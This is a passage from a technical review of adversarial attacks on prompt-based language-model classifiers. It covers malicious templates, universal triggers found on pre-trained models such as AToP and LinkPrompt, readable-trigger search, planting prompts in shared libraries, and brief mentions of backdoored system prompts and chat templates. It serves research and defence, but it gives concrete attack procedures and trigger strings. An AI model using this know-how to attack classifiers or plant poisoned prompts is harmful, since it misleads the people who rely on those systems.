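The value 49.08% appears three times in the results: for BERT with beam search, for RoBERTa-large with GPT-2's template, and for RoBERTa-base with random replacement and little data. This suggests that the models gave the same answer for every sentence in those cases. According to Potts's *Supervised sentiment analysis*, the SST development set has 428 negative and 444 positive sentences once the neutral ones are left out. A classifier that always answered "negative" would get 428 of 872 right, or 49.08%.

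This is an inference, because Shi and colleagues give no separate figures for the two classes, but other details support it. Fourteen of their sixteen SST-2 accuracies match a whole number of correct answers out of 872, if the last digit is sometimes cut off instead of rounded. Only about two would match by chance. Shi and colleagues therefore seem to have tested on this 872-example development set, though they describe about 1,000 evenly split examples. GPT-2's template also contains "disgusting" and "unfortunate", which could easily push every answer to "negative". A constant "positive" would score 50.92%, so a search for the lowest accuracy would choose a constant "negative".

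### A flattering choice and a flattering baseline

The paper's introduction describes choosing the final template by its accuracy on the training data. In the method section and the printed algorithm for random replacement, the attacker uses training accuracy to choose which token to insert in each round, but then measures the new template on the test set and, at the end, keeps the one with the lowest test accuracy. Potts tells students never to develop a system based on test-set scores, because the scores then stop predicting performance on new data. Shin and colleagues avoided this problem with AutoPrompt by choosing the prompt on development data and scoring it on a separate test set.

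A classifier that guesses at random on 872 reviews gets 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the lowest of 50 independent guessers would typically score about 46%. Successive templates are not independent because they share most of their tokens, so the effect of picking the lowest score should be smaller here. Some of the figures around 47% could still come from templates that only reduce the classifier to chance. The 42.43% for random replacement on RoBERTa-large is too low for that explanation. The 33.02% for beam search is even harder to explain that way, because the paper describes beam search as choosing templates on training data. This difference in selection may also explain why random replacement kept up with beam search so well.

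The AutoPrompt baseline inflates the drop in a different way, because the drop includes the loss of a good template as well as the harm from a bad one. Shin and colleagues' scores for their handwritten template roughly indicate how much each contributes.

| Model on SST-2 | Malicious template | Drop from AutoPrompt | Drop from handwritten template |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 44.61% | 37.7 points | 18.6 points |
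| RoBERTa-large | 33.02% | 56.8 points | 52.2 points |

About half of the reported damage disappears for BERT, but most of it remains for RoBERTa-large. The comparison is only approximate, since Shin and colleagues used "terrible" and "fantastic" as label words with the handwritten template and probably tested on different sentences. No whole number of correct answers out of 872 gives the 82.30% BERT baseline in Shi and colleagues' table, but the figure matches the test score that Shin and colleagues published, so Shi and colleagues may have copied it.

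### More readable templates do less damage

A builder might notice a string of nonsense in a template, so Shi and colleagues also measured perplexity. A perplexity of 77 means that the language model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of about 1/77. Shi and colleagues report one template per method, all for RoBERTa-large on SST-2.

| Method | Perplexity | Accuracy under attack | Template tokens |
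|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1,506 | 33.02% | whereas Hammer'' effectiveness Ctrl |
| Random replacement | 145 | 42.43% | Cue imperfect packets perfume Ner |
| GPT-2 | 77 | 49.08% | convenience, series disgusting unfortunate disable |

Among the three templates, those with lower perplexity do less damage, but with so few it is hard to tell whether fluency itself limits the damage. The GPT-2 method also searches fewer templates and uses the gradient only to choose the first word. If GPT-2 writes one continuation for each candidate, the attacker chooses among 100 templates, compared with 900 for a beam of two. A larger search through fluent sequences might find a more harmful template.

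The perplexity figure is also weak evidence of whether a person would accept the template. "Convenience, series disgusting unfortunate disable" is still not a sentence, and its negative words would look suspicious in a template for film reviews. Wallace and colleagues called such words degenerate triggers. An attacker who wants the model to always predict "negative" could write a more readable template by hand, such as "a disgusting and unfortunate film", though nobody has measured how well it would work.

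### Breaking a handwritten template by rule

PromptAttack needs access to all the model's weights, and Shi and colleagues suggested an attack without that access as a next step. *COVER* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attacks handwritten templates using only the classifier's predictions. The researchers wrote ten rules for damaging a template such as "The sentiment is [mask]". Some rules misspell a word, as in "5entiment", or split it in two. Others move [mask], insert "little" before it, or put "sad" at both ends of the template.

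For each text, COVER first tries the two damaged templates that have succeeded most often so far. If neither changes the prediction, it tries "little" and "sad" together, then adds more damage at random until the prediction flips or the attempts run out. Tan and colleagues tested it on classifiers fine-tuned with eight-shot data. On RoBERTa-large, it succeeded on 99.8% of SST-2 texts, but on 27.7% of those in a hate-speech dataset and 31.7% of those in a collection of toxic comments. The average over eight datasets is 79.3%, although the paper's text gives 75.3%. The averages were 96.0% on BERT-base and 94.1% on RoBERTa-base.

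These rates are high partly because Tan and colleagues gave COVER 30 iterations per sentence. If each iteration had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. COVER also assumes an unusual attacker, who can rewrite the template before every prediction but cannot inspect the model. PromptAttack's template is fixed, so an attacker has to plant it only once.

### How a bad template could get into use

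A shared library is the obvious place to plant a malicious template. *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) describes one from the same year as PromptAttack, with about 2,000 prompts for roughly 170 datasets. The library's rules require prompts to be in natural language and clear enough for a non-specialist adult to understand the task. Another contributor reviews each prompt before it is added. "Cue imperfect packets perfume Ner" would almost certainly be rejected. Nonsense would attract less attention in a collection of machine-searched templates, because AutoPrompt's good templates also look like nonsense.

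For the attack to work, the builder would still have to use the template without testing it. PromptAttack is designed to do as much damage as possible, which makes its templates easy to catch. On ten positive and ten negative reviews, a classifier that always answers "negative" gets ten right, while one with 90% accuracy gets about eighteen. Fine-tuning would probably undo much of the damage as well. Shi and colleagues' search scores templates on the model without fine-tuning it for each one, and in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a little fine-tuning made up for most of the harm even when the two label words were swapped.

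Not every prompt library has PromptSource's review process. The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw in LangChain Hub, a public collection of prompts, models and AI agents. Attackers could publish an agent that secretly sent users' messages through the attackers' server. INCIBE's security notice *CVE-2026-45134* (2026) describes a second flaw, since fixed, in software that downloads prompts from the related LangSmith Hub. The software treated a stranger's public prompt the same as one written in-house, although either could contain settings that change how a program runs. OSV's advisory on the same flaw, *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026), recommends treating prompts as "executable configuration" and reviewing them like program code. Both flaws involved settings distributed with a prompt or agent, and neither depended on a gradient-searched template.

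A planted prompt is more likely to survive testing if it does harm only in chosen cases. *PARASITE* (2025) considers an attacker who uploads a useful system prompt (the standing instructions for a chat model) that produces false answers only to selected questions. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar risk from chat templates, small programs that put a conversation into the format a model expects. They count 3,130 different templates in the 1.8 million model files of one common format on the sharing site Hugging Face.

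## Triggers found on the pre-trained model that survive fine-tuning

In AToP, by Xu and colleagues, the attacker searches for a trigger on the public pre-trained model and uses it against classifiers built on that model, without seeing their tasks, data or fine-tuned weights. Unlike PromptAttack, AToP doesn't require labelled data from the task or control of the template.

### A search without labelled data

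The search uses the same exercise as pre-training. Xu and colleagues took passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, hid one word in each and put a trigger near the blank. The hidden word is the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. They then looked for the trigger that makes the model worst at guessing the hidden words, which means minimizing

$$L(t) = \frac{1}{|D'|} \sum_{(x', y) \in D'} \log F(x', t)_y$$

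$D'$ is the set of passages, $x'$ is a passage with a blank, $y$ is the hidden word, and $F(x', t)_y$ is the probability the pre-trained model assigns to $y$ when the passage contains the trigger $t$.

In the invented sentence "The harbour closed in 1962 after a storm damaged the outer wall and two of its piers beyond easy repair", the attacker hides "repair" and inserts the trigger two words before it, so the end reads "its piers [trigger] beyond easy [mask]". If the model gives "repair" a probability of 60% without the trigger and 3% with it, the natural logarithm of the probability falls from −0.5 to −3.5. A good trigger causes a large average fall over many passages.

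Wallace and colleagues aimed each search at a particular label. An AToP attacker does not know the labels, so the search selects triggers that make the correct word less probable, whatever the model predicts instead.

The rest of the procedure is the gradient search described earlier, starting from random tokens. Xu and colleagues used 512 passages per trigger, in 32 batches of 16, and a beam of five. In their printed algorithm, the shortlist also holds five tokens, so the search tests up to 25 new versions of the trigger at each position. For a five-token trigger, that makes about 4,000 versions across the 32 batches, each tested on 16 passages. Xu and Wang's search, which adds one term to the same objective, took about an hour on one NVIDIA A100 processor to find a five-token trigger.

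AToP's shortlist of five is much smaller than those Wallace and colleagues used, so its results may understate what a longer search could find.

### Guessing where the blank will be

Xu and colleagues put the blank near one end of each practice passage to match the usual templates. To imitate a blank before the text, they hid one of the first 10% of the words and put the trigger after it. To imitate a blank after the text, they hid one of the last 10% and put the trigger before it. In both cases they left zero to four words between the trigger and the blank, to stand in for template words such as "It was".

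The attack uses two kinds of trigger. The search for an all-purpose trigger uses practice passages in both arrangements, while the search for a position-sensitive trigger uses passages in only one. The all-purpose set has three triggers. The position-sensitive set has three for each arrangement, and the attacker uses the three that suit the victim's template. "Videos Loading Replay" is an all-purpose trigger of three tokens, and "Code Videos Replay <iframe" belongs to the five-token set. Many of the others also resemble leftovers from web pages.

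An attacker using the all-purpose triggers still needs to know a little about the victim. In every template that Xu and colleagues list, the trigger goes between the text and the blank, so the attacker has to know which end of the text to add it to. An attacker who didn't know could put a trigger at both ends, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

### Results on six tasks

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on six tasks and attacked the resulting classifiers. Two were sentiment classification tasks, on IMDB and SST. The other four were detecting fake product reviews, fake news and Twitter hate speech, and sorting news into four topics. The fake-news data comes from research on satirical news. The researchers trained on 16 examples per class, or 64 for fake reviews and fake news because those tasks are harder.

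Each task had four templates, two handwritten and two containing only the blank. Each kind had one version with the blank before the text and one with it after. The table gives attack success rates for five-token triggers, averaged over the four templates. The figure after each ± is the spread between templates, apparently a standard deviation.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Random words | All-purpose | Position-sensitive |
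|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 85.9% | 17.7 ± 13.9% | 49.4 ± 39.6% | 36.0 ± 21.2% |
| Fake news | 76.8% | 12.8 ± 7.9% | 64.5 ± 30.8% | 61.8 ± 23.9% |
| Hate speech | 81.8% | 29.2 ± 16.9% | 44.3 ± 14.0% | 51.1 ± 17.4% |
| IMDB | 85.7% | 8.1 ± 5.4% | 50.2 ± 31.7% | 43.7 ± 7.4% |
| SST | 85.5% | 33.0 ± 21.0% | 57.8 ± 37.8% | 62.6 ± 21.6% |
| News topics | 87.1% | 5.6 ± 4.5% | 24.1 ± 26.9% | 43.9 ± 38.3% |
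| Average | 83.8% | 17.7% | 48.4% | 49.9% |

The position-sensitive triggers flipped 49.9% of correct predictions on average, 32 points more than random words did. The difference ranged from 18 points on fake reviews to 49 on fake news. On SST, random words alone could account for more than half of the 62.6%.

Knowing the position of the blank helped mainly with short triggers. With three tokens, the position-sensitive set averaged 36.0% and the all-purpose set 29.3%, compared with 12.4% for random words. With five tokens, the two sets did about equally well overall, with the all-purpose set ahead on three of the six tasks.

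Because of the any-of-three rule, the average single trigger in a set that scores 49.9% could have a success rate between 17% and 49.9%, depending on how often the triggers succeed on the same inputs. In Xu and Wang's single-trigger rerun of AToP, the starting rates in one test work out at 62.6% on SST-2 and 57.2% on hate speech for five-token triggers, slightly above the rates Xu and colleagues got with three attempts. The triggers in a set therefore probably succeed on many of the same inputs. The comparison is loose, though, because Xu and Wang used only templates with the blank after the text.

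The three attempts also make it hard to tell how the triggers affect each class. Suppose one trigger makes a sentiment classifier answer "bad" every time, and another makes it answer "good" every time. On a balanced test set, each flips about half of the correct predictions, so trying both flips all of them. A success rate well above 50% on a two-class task is therefore no evidence that any single trigger works on both classes. Xu and colleagues describe their triggers as applicable to arbitrary labels, but they don't report results for each class separately.

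### Handwritten and bare templates

Success rates differ widely between templates, which the averages do not show. The three-token all-purpose triggers averaged a 23.0% success rate on news topics, with a spread of 35.0 points. Rates of about 5% on three templates and 75% on the fourth would produce those figures. Two high rates and two low ones could not, because the low ones would have to be negative. The average therefore comes mostly from one template on which the triggers usually succeeded.

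Xu and colleagues also give separate results for handwritten and bare templates, averaged over both kinds of five-token trigger.

| Task | Handwritten template | Success, handwritten | Success, bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | [ [mask] review ] | 15.2% | 70.1% |
| Fake news | It was [mask]. | 60.9% | 65.4% |
| Hate speech | [ [mask] speech ] | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| IMDB | It was [mask]. | 37.9% | 55.9% |
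| SST | It was [mask]. | 36.1% | 84.3% |
| News topics | [ [mask] news ] | 7.6% | 60.5% |

The triggers did better against the bare template than against handwritten ones on every task, averaging 65.4% compared with 32.9%. On fake reviews, news topics and SST, the rates for handwritten templates are close to what random words achieved across all four templates. Random words probably do less damage to handwritten templates too, so the search may still have helped on these tasks. Xu and colleagues do not report the random baseline for each kind of template, so the size of any gain is unknown.

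A few words around the blank could help in two ways. They limit what fits there, since only some words make sense before "news", and they separate the trigger from the blank when the blank comes last. With a bare template, the trigger is the only text between the review and the blank, so it acts as the template. The handwritten templates with a noun after the blank had the two lowest success rates, which fits the first explanation. But each kind of wording appeared on different tasks, so the tasks may account for the difference.

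Xu and Wang's experiments only partly agree with those of Xu and colleagues. They also found a large gap between the two kinds of template on news topics, both sentiment tasks and hate speech, but little difference on fake news or fake reviews. Xu and colleagues had found one of their largest gaps on fake reviews. Xu and Wang suggest that a simple handwritten template gives little protection on the two detection tasks because those tasks are harder. The two papers also did not test quite the same thing, since Xu and Wang's template for fake reviews has no square brackets and they never put the blank first.

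The position of the blank made little difference. The average success rate was 50.5% when the blank came before the text and 47.8% when it came after, and each position was more vulnerable on three tasks.

### More training examples weaken the attack

Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on classifiers trained with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 examples per class, and concluded that more training data reduces the attack's success rate. But the attack still did well on fake news with 64 examples per class, where clean accuracy was the lowest of all. A classifier that is often wrong probably makes many of its correct decisions by a narrow margin, and these are easy to flip.

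In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect with other attacks. They tested classifiers on AdvGLUE, a collection of texts that were altered by 14 attack methods and then checked for validity by people. As the number of training examples rose from 16 to 256 per class, the classifiers lost a smaller share of their normal accuracy on the altered texts. Larger models also lost less. With 64 examples per class, the prompt-based method of Gao and colleagues lost more than a conventional classifier on five of six tasks. Combining classifiers trained with different templates removed this disadvantage.

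The AdvGLUE results are some evidence that few-shot training leaves a classifier fragile in general, and that part of AToP's success comes from this fragility. They do not test inherited triggers, because AdvGLUE's changes are specific to each text and come from attacks on other models.

### Why should a trigger survive fine-tuning?

Xu and colleagues' hypothesis is that triggers that mislead a pre-trained model also mislead the classifiers built on it. The reasoning behind this runs as follows:

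1. The trigger disturbs the pre-trained model's prediction for the blank.
2. Light fine-tuning with a template changes that prediction only a little.
3. The classifier reads its label from the same blank.
4. The trigger therefore disturbs every classifier of this kind.

The triggers very likely do disturb the pre-trained model, since the search aims directly at this, but Xu and colleagues do not report how often the model guesses hidden words correctly with and without the finished triggers. The disturbance also may not be the kind that misleads a classifier, because a classifier compares only the label words, while the search tries to make the correct word improbable among all the words in the vocabulary.

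Suppose the model's only words are "good", "bad" and "share", and that after a positive review they score 4, 2 and 0. The model gives "good" a probability of 87%. A trigger then raises the score of "share" to 9 without changing the other two. The probability of "good" falls to 0.7%, so the trigger does very well on the search's objective. But the classifier compares only "good" and "bad", and it still gives them 88% and 12%, the same as before the trigger.

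In terms of vectors, the trigger moves the vector at the blank from $h$ to $h + \delta$, and the gap between the two label scores changes by

$$(w_{good} - w_{bad}) \cdot \delta$$

This product can be zero even when $\delta$ is large. Xu and colleagues plotted the vectors at the blank with and without a trigger, and the two groups were clearly separate in most cases. However, their plots show the directions in which the vectors vary most, which may differ from the direction that separates "good" from "bad". The success rate is better evidence, because it shows that the shift often crosses the boundary between labels. The objective does not guarantee this, which may be one reason the results vary so much.

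**The effect of fine-tuning.** Xu and colleagues assume that fine-tuning changes the model little. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested a precise version of this idea on RoBERTa-base, a smaller relative of the model in the AToP experiments. Let $f(x; \theta)$ be a label's score for text $x$ when the model has weights $\theta$. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, then

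$$f(x; \theta_1) \approx f(x; \theta_0) + \nabla f(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

The gradient on the right comes from the pre-trained model, so fine-tuning only reweights features that the model already had.

Malladi and colleagues tested this approximation by fine-tuning on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They checked whether it recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, whether the gradients stayed similar, and whether a classifier built only on the pre-trained model's gradients came within 10% of the fine-tuned accuracy. They chose the pass marks by hand, and eight tasks consistently passed. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, the gradient-based classifier reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. The news topic task passed with plain gradient descent but not with Adam, and Xu and colleagues used a variant of Adam.

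This is decent support for sentiment tasks, but it concerns ordinary texts without triggers. Applying the approximation to a text with and without the trigger $t$ shows what else has to be true. Fine-tuning changes the trigger's effect on the score by about

$$\left[\nabla f(x, t; \theta_0) - \nabla f(x; \theta_0)\right] \cdot (\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

The trigger's effect survives if fine-tuning changes it only slightly relative to its original size. A trigger that changes the model's output a lot may well also change the gradient with respect to the weights a lot, so a small change in the weights doesn't guarantee that the effect survives. A direct test would measure the trigger's effect on the same texts before and after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues made such a comparison for conventional classifiers, but their plots for prompt-based ones show only the fine-tuned model.

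The triggers of their backdoor, BToP, still worked almost every time after fine-tuning, even with 128 examples per class, so a response at the blank can survive if it is strong enough. AToP's triggers shift the vector at the blank less and weaken with more fine-tuning data.

The results for templates are harder to reconcile with the argument. Malladi and colleagues found that a sensible template is crucial for fine-tuning to behave like a small change. Handwritten templates should therefore preserve more of the pre-trained model's weakness than bare ones, yet they resist the triggers better. This may be because they start with a wider gap between the label words. A trigger that shifts the gap by 3 points flips a prediction with a gap of 2 but not one with a gap of 4, even if the shift survived fine-tuning equally well in both. If so, a trigger's success depends both on how much disturbance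 the classifier inherits and on how sure the classifier was to begin with.

A prompt-based classifier's only output is its prediction for a blank, so it necessarily shares that blank with the pre-trained model. A conventional classifier reads its label from a different position through a new layer, so triggers found on the pre-trained model should do much worse there. Xu and colleagues confirmed this, even after adapting the search to that position.

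### How universal is the vulnerability?

Xu and colleagues write that triggers from a pre-trained model can "universally attack all downstream" prompt-based classifiers. Their results largely support the part of this claim that the attacker doesn't need to know the task. One set of triggers, found using Wikipedia text, was more effective than random words against classifiers for fake reviews, hate speech and news topics. An attacker could therefore prepare such triggers before the victim had chosen a task.

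"All" is too strong. With handwritten templates, the triggers flipped only 7.6% of correct predictions on news topics, and most builders would write at least a few words around the blank. All six tasks involve a single text and at most four classes, so none resembles inference tasks, where a classifier compares two sentences. All the classifiers learned from small training sets. The triggers also had some effect on classifiers built on BERT, but those were few-shot too and used the same templates. The evidence suggests a weakness common to prompt-based classifiers trained on few examples, which is serious mainly when the template has no words around the blank.

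Later work on larger models also finds that attacks carry over only partly to fine-tuned versions. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that jailbreaks optimized on a released chat model worked better on its fine-tuned versions than jailbreaks from unrelated models did. Averaged over eight model families, a standard gradient attack optimized on the released model succeeded against the fine-tuned versions about 22% of the time, compared with 50% when the attacker had access to the fine-tuned model. For models that also take images, *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that adversarial images made on the base model often fail after full fine-tuning, although a search designed to account for fine-tuning does much better.

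## LinkPrompt and the search for readable triggers

AToP's triggers work on classifiers that the attacker has never seen, but a string like "Code Videos Replay <iframe" is easy to spot. Simply checking how common its words are can expose such a trigger. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, point out that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" appear an average of 14 times in a standard collection of film-review sentences, while the words in ordinary reviews appear an average of 6,700 times. Several groups have therefore looked for triggers that read more like normal English.

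### What "natural" can mean

A trigger can read well on its own, fit the text around it, or escape a reader's notice. "Researchers recommend regular testing" is good English, but it makes no sense at the end of a film review. "Related Articles" isn't a sentence, yet many readers would skip over it at the bottom of a story copied from a website. Five odd words are also easier to miss in an IMDB review, which averages 234 words, than in an SST-2 sentence, which averages 17.

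A universal trigger can hardly suit every text, because the same words are added to all of them. A few phrases come close, such as "that's just my opinion", but people write this in good and bad reviews alike, so it gives a classifier little evidence for either label. The triggers of AToP and LinkPrompt also have to work on news items, tweets and product reviews. Xu and Wang consider it unrealistic to relate a universal trigger to its input, so they designed LinkPrompt only to relate the trigger's words to one another.

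A trigger that blends in with the text may also change what the text means. This happened with universal triggers for fact-checking models, which decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), adding triggers to claims lowered the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.264. But the triggers often reversed the claim's meaning, so the model's new answer could be right. A second search objective, which rewarded similarity to the original claim, preserved the meaning better in five of the six attack directions. It also made the attack much weaker, by 0.642 when the goal was to turn "supports" into "refutes".

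### Letting a text generator write the trigger

Song and colleagues searched only among phrases that a text generator produces. Their generator turns a list of random numbers, the noise vector, into a short phrase. An attacker can't change a token slightly, but can change these numbers slightly, so the search can follow the gradient directly. Each step moves the noise vector $n$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss on the correct label:

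$$n_{t+1} = \Pi\left[n_t + \eta \nabla_{n_t} \mathcal{L}\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If the step takes the vector farther than 10 from its starting point, $\Pi$ moves it back to that distance, because the generator produces poor English when its input is unusual. The generator's choice of words is still discrete, so Song and colleagues used a standard approximation to pass the gradient through it.

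The search started from 256 random points and ranked the resulting phrases by $m_1 + 0.05\,m_2$, where $m_1$ is the classifier's accuracy under attack and $m_2$ is GPT-2's average loss per token. One unit of GPT-2 loss counts as much as five percentage points of accuracy. For eight-word triggers on negative reviews, including GPT-2's loss in the ranking weakened the attack slightly, raising accuracy under attack from 7.68% to 8.55%. It also lowered GPT-2's loss from 8.88 to 6.65, reducing perplexity from about 7,200 to 770.

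The table gives the classifier's accuracy on film-review sentences with a trigger added, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Without a trigger, the classifier got 89.00% of positive sentences and 82.57% of negative ones right.

| Reviews | Trigger length | Best of 256 random strings | Best of 256 generated phrases | Generator with gradient | Token search of Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
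| Positive | 3 | 49.17% | 54.46% | 43.01% | 18.92% |
| Positive | 5 | 47.19% | 50.28% | 25.85% | 10.67% |
| Positive | 8 | 41.58% | 43.23% | 26.95% | 15.51% |
| Negative | 3 | 32.79% | 66.78% | 19.96% | 9.10% |
| Negative | 5 | 23.90% | 43.75% | 17.11% | 5.26% |
| Negative | 8 | 20.07% | 39.69% | 8.55% | 2.85% |

Following the gradient improved the attack in every row, by up to 47 points over unguided phrases from the same generator. But the unrestricted token search always did better, by 6 to 24 points. Random strings were also very effective here, because the attacker could try 256 and keep the best.

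Song and colleagues found almost no correlation between success and GPT-2 loss among their 256 candidates for one attack, and concluded that naturalness and success need not conflict. But all of those candidates came from the same generator, so the comparison excludes the nonsense strings that a token search can produce. The differences in the table are a better measure of how much readability reduces attack success.

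Some of the triggers are real phrases, such as "combined energy efficiency", which reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 19.96%. Others, such as "a flat explosion empty over", resemble English only superficially. Song and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare their generated triggers with those found by the token search. The workers preferred the generated trigger in 77.78% of judgements and the searched one in 10.93%, and were unsure about the rest. When they saw each trigger in front of a real text, their preference for the generated one fell to 61.16%. When judging single texts, workers rated 44.27% of those with a generated trigger as natural, compared with 22.84% of those with a searched trigger and 83.11% of those without a trigger. The generator therefore made triggers more readable, but they still did not fit the text well.

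On the inference task, readable triggers make it even harder to decide whether the classifier is wrong. Placing "He was jailed" in front of the hypothesis lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.76% to 0.06%. But like "sad" in the earlier attack, the phrase adds a claim that the premise may not support. The generator's best unguided three-word phrase lowered accuracy to 0.09%, which suggests that breaking an entailment takes very little skill.

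### Sampling from BERT and filtering by grammar

A masked language model can also write trigger phrases. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack via Conditional Sampling for Text Classification*, started with a row of blanks. They repeatedly picked a random position, blanked it, and drew a new word from BERT's predictions, which depend on the words on both sides. They then kept either the new word or the old one, based on the classifier's loss and accuracy with the trigger in place.

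| Dataset and original label | Sampled trigger | Token search |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, negative | 74.0% | 84.3% |
| SST-2, positive | 80.1% | 89.1% |
| IMDB, negative | 51.3% | 65.2% |
| IMDB, positive | 50.1% | 57.6% |

These success rates are 8 to 14 points below those of the token search, although one passage in the paper says they are higher. The triggers are also less readable than one might expect from the method. For example, "Speedy empty constraints both on aimlessly" is not a phrase. One of the IMDB triggers contains "absolutely amazing enjoyable", which is praise and may change the correct label.

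In Zhang and colleagues' human study, 78.6% of judgements favoured the sampled trigger on its own and 71.4% favoured it in context. They describe 50 pairs with five judgements each, but no whole number of judgements out of 250, or out of 125, gives 78.6%. All the percentages they report fit a total of 42, so the study may have been smaller than described.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept the token search but allowed only three-word triggers that match a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb-adjective-noun. It also added GPT-2's perplexity to the score with a weight of 0.00005. At that weight, lowering the perplexity from 1,000 to 100 improves the score by only 0.045, while the classifier's loss runs from about 0 to 5. The perplexity term can remove the worst gibberish but barely separates an awkward phrase from a good one, so the grammatical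 patterns probably account for most of the triggers' readability.

Arockiaraj and colleagues' best trigger for positive reviews, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", is fluent and reduced accuracy to 4%, but it is also openly negative. Likewise, "wondrously radiant vitality", which reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 12%, is openly positive. Wallace and colleagues had excluded sentiment words from their triggers for this reason. Without such a rule, an attacker hardly needs a search, since "bad bad bad" alone lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 38%. The accuracies come from development data, and the paper shows the trigger with the lowest accuracy for each method. Arockiaraj and colleagues did not ask people to rate the triggers.

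### LinkPrompt's two losses

All three of these methods need the classifier they attack, or at least a similar one, during the search, whereas LinkPrompt, like AToP, needs only the public pre-trained model. Xu and Wang also keep AToP's objective as their attack loss, $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$, the average log-probability of the hidden words in the practice passages. The attacker tries to minimize this loss.

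LinkPrompt adds a fluency loss, which Xu and Wang call the semantic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sem}(t) = -\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=2}^{L} F(t_i \mid t_{1:i-1})$$

The trigger $t$ has $L$ tokens. For each token after the first, the attacker takes the model's probability for that token given the trigger tokens before it. If these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2 for a three-token trigger, the fluency loss is −0.3, the negative of their average. The formula does not include the review or passage, so the loss rewards only links between the trigger's own words.

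The search minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathcal{L}_{adv}(t) + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{sem}(t)$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to fluency. With $\alpha = 0$ the second term disappears and only AToP's objective is left, so Xu and Wang use this setting as their AToP baseline.

The search works like AToP's, with 16 passages per batch and a beam of five, but uses the combined loss throughout. The attacker uses the gradient of this loss to shortlist tokens, then tries each one in the trigger and measures both losses again.

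The shortlist may miss many fluent tokens. If the program takes the gradient with respect to the input embedding, as gradient searches usually do, that gradient shows how a token affects the probability of later tokens. It doesn't show how well the token follows from the earlier ones, because in that calculation the token is the outcome and not an input. The last token has no later tokens to affect, so the fluency part of its gradient would be zero. A token that completes the phrase well would reach the shortlist only because of its effect on the attack, and its fluency would count only when the attacker measured both losses again.

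### How α changes the winner

Suppose a two-token trigger starts with "Related" and three candidates for the second token have reached the shortlist. The numbers here are invented.

| Second token | Attack loss | Probability after "Related" | Total at α = 0 | Total at α = 0.1 | Total at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iframe | −3.60 | 0.0 | **−3.60** | −3.60 | −3.60 |
| Videos | −3.58 | 0.3 | −3.58 | **−3.61** | −3.88 |
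| Articles | −3.40 | 0.6 | −3.40 | −3.46 | **−4.00** |

The search chooses "iframe" when $\alpha = 0$, because it makes the hidden words least probable. "Videos" is almost as good for the attack and much more likely after "Related", so the search chooses it once $\alpha$ passes 0.02/0.3 (about 0.07). It chooses "Articles" from 0.6 upwards, where that word's better fit outweighs its weaker attack. The typical probability of a hidden word is 3.3% with "Articles", compared with 2.7% with "iframe".

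In a five-token trigger, each link makes up only a quarter of the fluency loss, so $\alpha$ would have to be four times as large for the same improvement in one link to have the same effect. The two-token example also leaves out that changing a token affects how well the later tokens follow from it.

Fluency is an average of probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1 and can never change the total by more than $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, going from complete nonsense to a perfectly predictable phrase changes the total only as much as lowering a hidden word's probability from 3% to 2.97%. At $\alpha = 1$, it changes the total as much as lowering that probability from 3% to 1.1%. Xu and Wang tested values from 0.01 to 1 for five-token triggers and from 0.001 to 0.1 for seven-token ones. If their program follows the formula, the smallest of these values can do little more than break ties between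 triggers.

The formula also averages the probabilities themselves, while perplexity uses their logarithms. Suppose the four links in one trigger have probabilities of 0.9, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, and the four links in another each have a probability of 0.2. The first trigger has the higher average, 0.226 compared with 0.2, but its perplexity over those links is about 180, compared with 5 for the second. LinkPrompt's objective can therefore favor one stock phrase surrounded by unrelated words over a sequence in which every word is fairly plausible.

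The paper also does not explain how the program gets these probabilities from RoBERTa. RoBERTa learned to fill blanks using the words on both sides, whereas the formula needs the probability of the next token given only the earlier ones. An attacker could put a blank after the earlier tokens and read off the prediction. This gives a usable score, but it favours words that can end a text, because nothing follows the blank. Alternatively, the attacker could feed in the whole trigger and read the prediction at each position. The input would then include the token being predicted, and the model would probably give a high probability to almost anything, so the score would hardly measure fluency at all.

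### Success on the original model

Xu and Wang attacked classifiers they had fine-tuned from RoBERTa-large on the same six kinds of task as AToP. With five-token triggers, at least one value of $\alpha$ gave a success rate above 70% on every task, and close to 100% on news topics, SST-2 and IMDB. At least one value also did better than AToP on each task.

The LinkPrompt paper presents most of these rates in a chart, but a later test of a text filter gives the rate after filtering and the change, so the rates before filtering can be calculated. For that test, the researchers chose LinkPrompt triggers with success rates comparable to AToP's and divided them into a stronger and a weaker group.

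| Task | Trigger length | AToP | LinkPrompt, stronger | LinkPrompt, weaker | LinkPrompt, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 3 | 52.2% | 52.4% | 30.0% | 41.2% |
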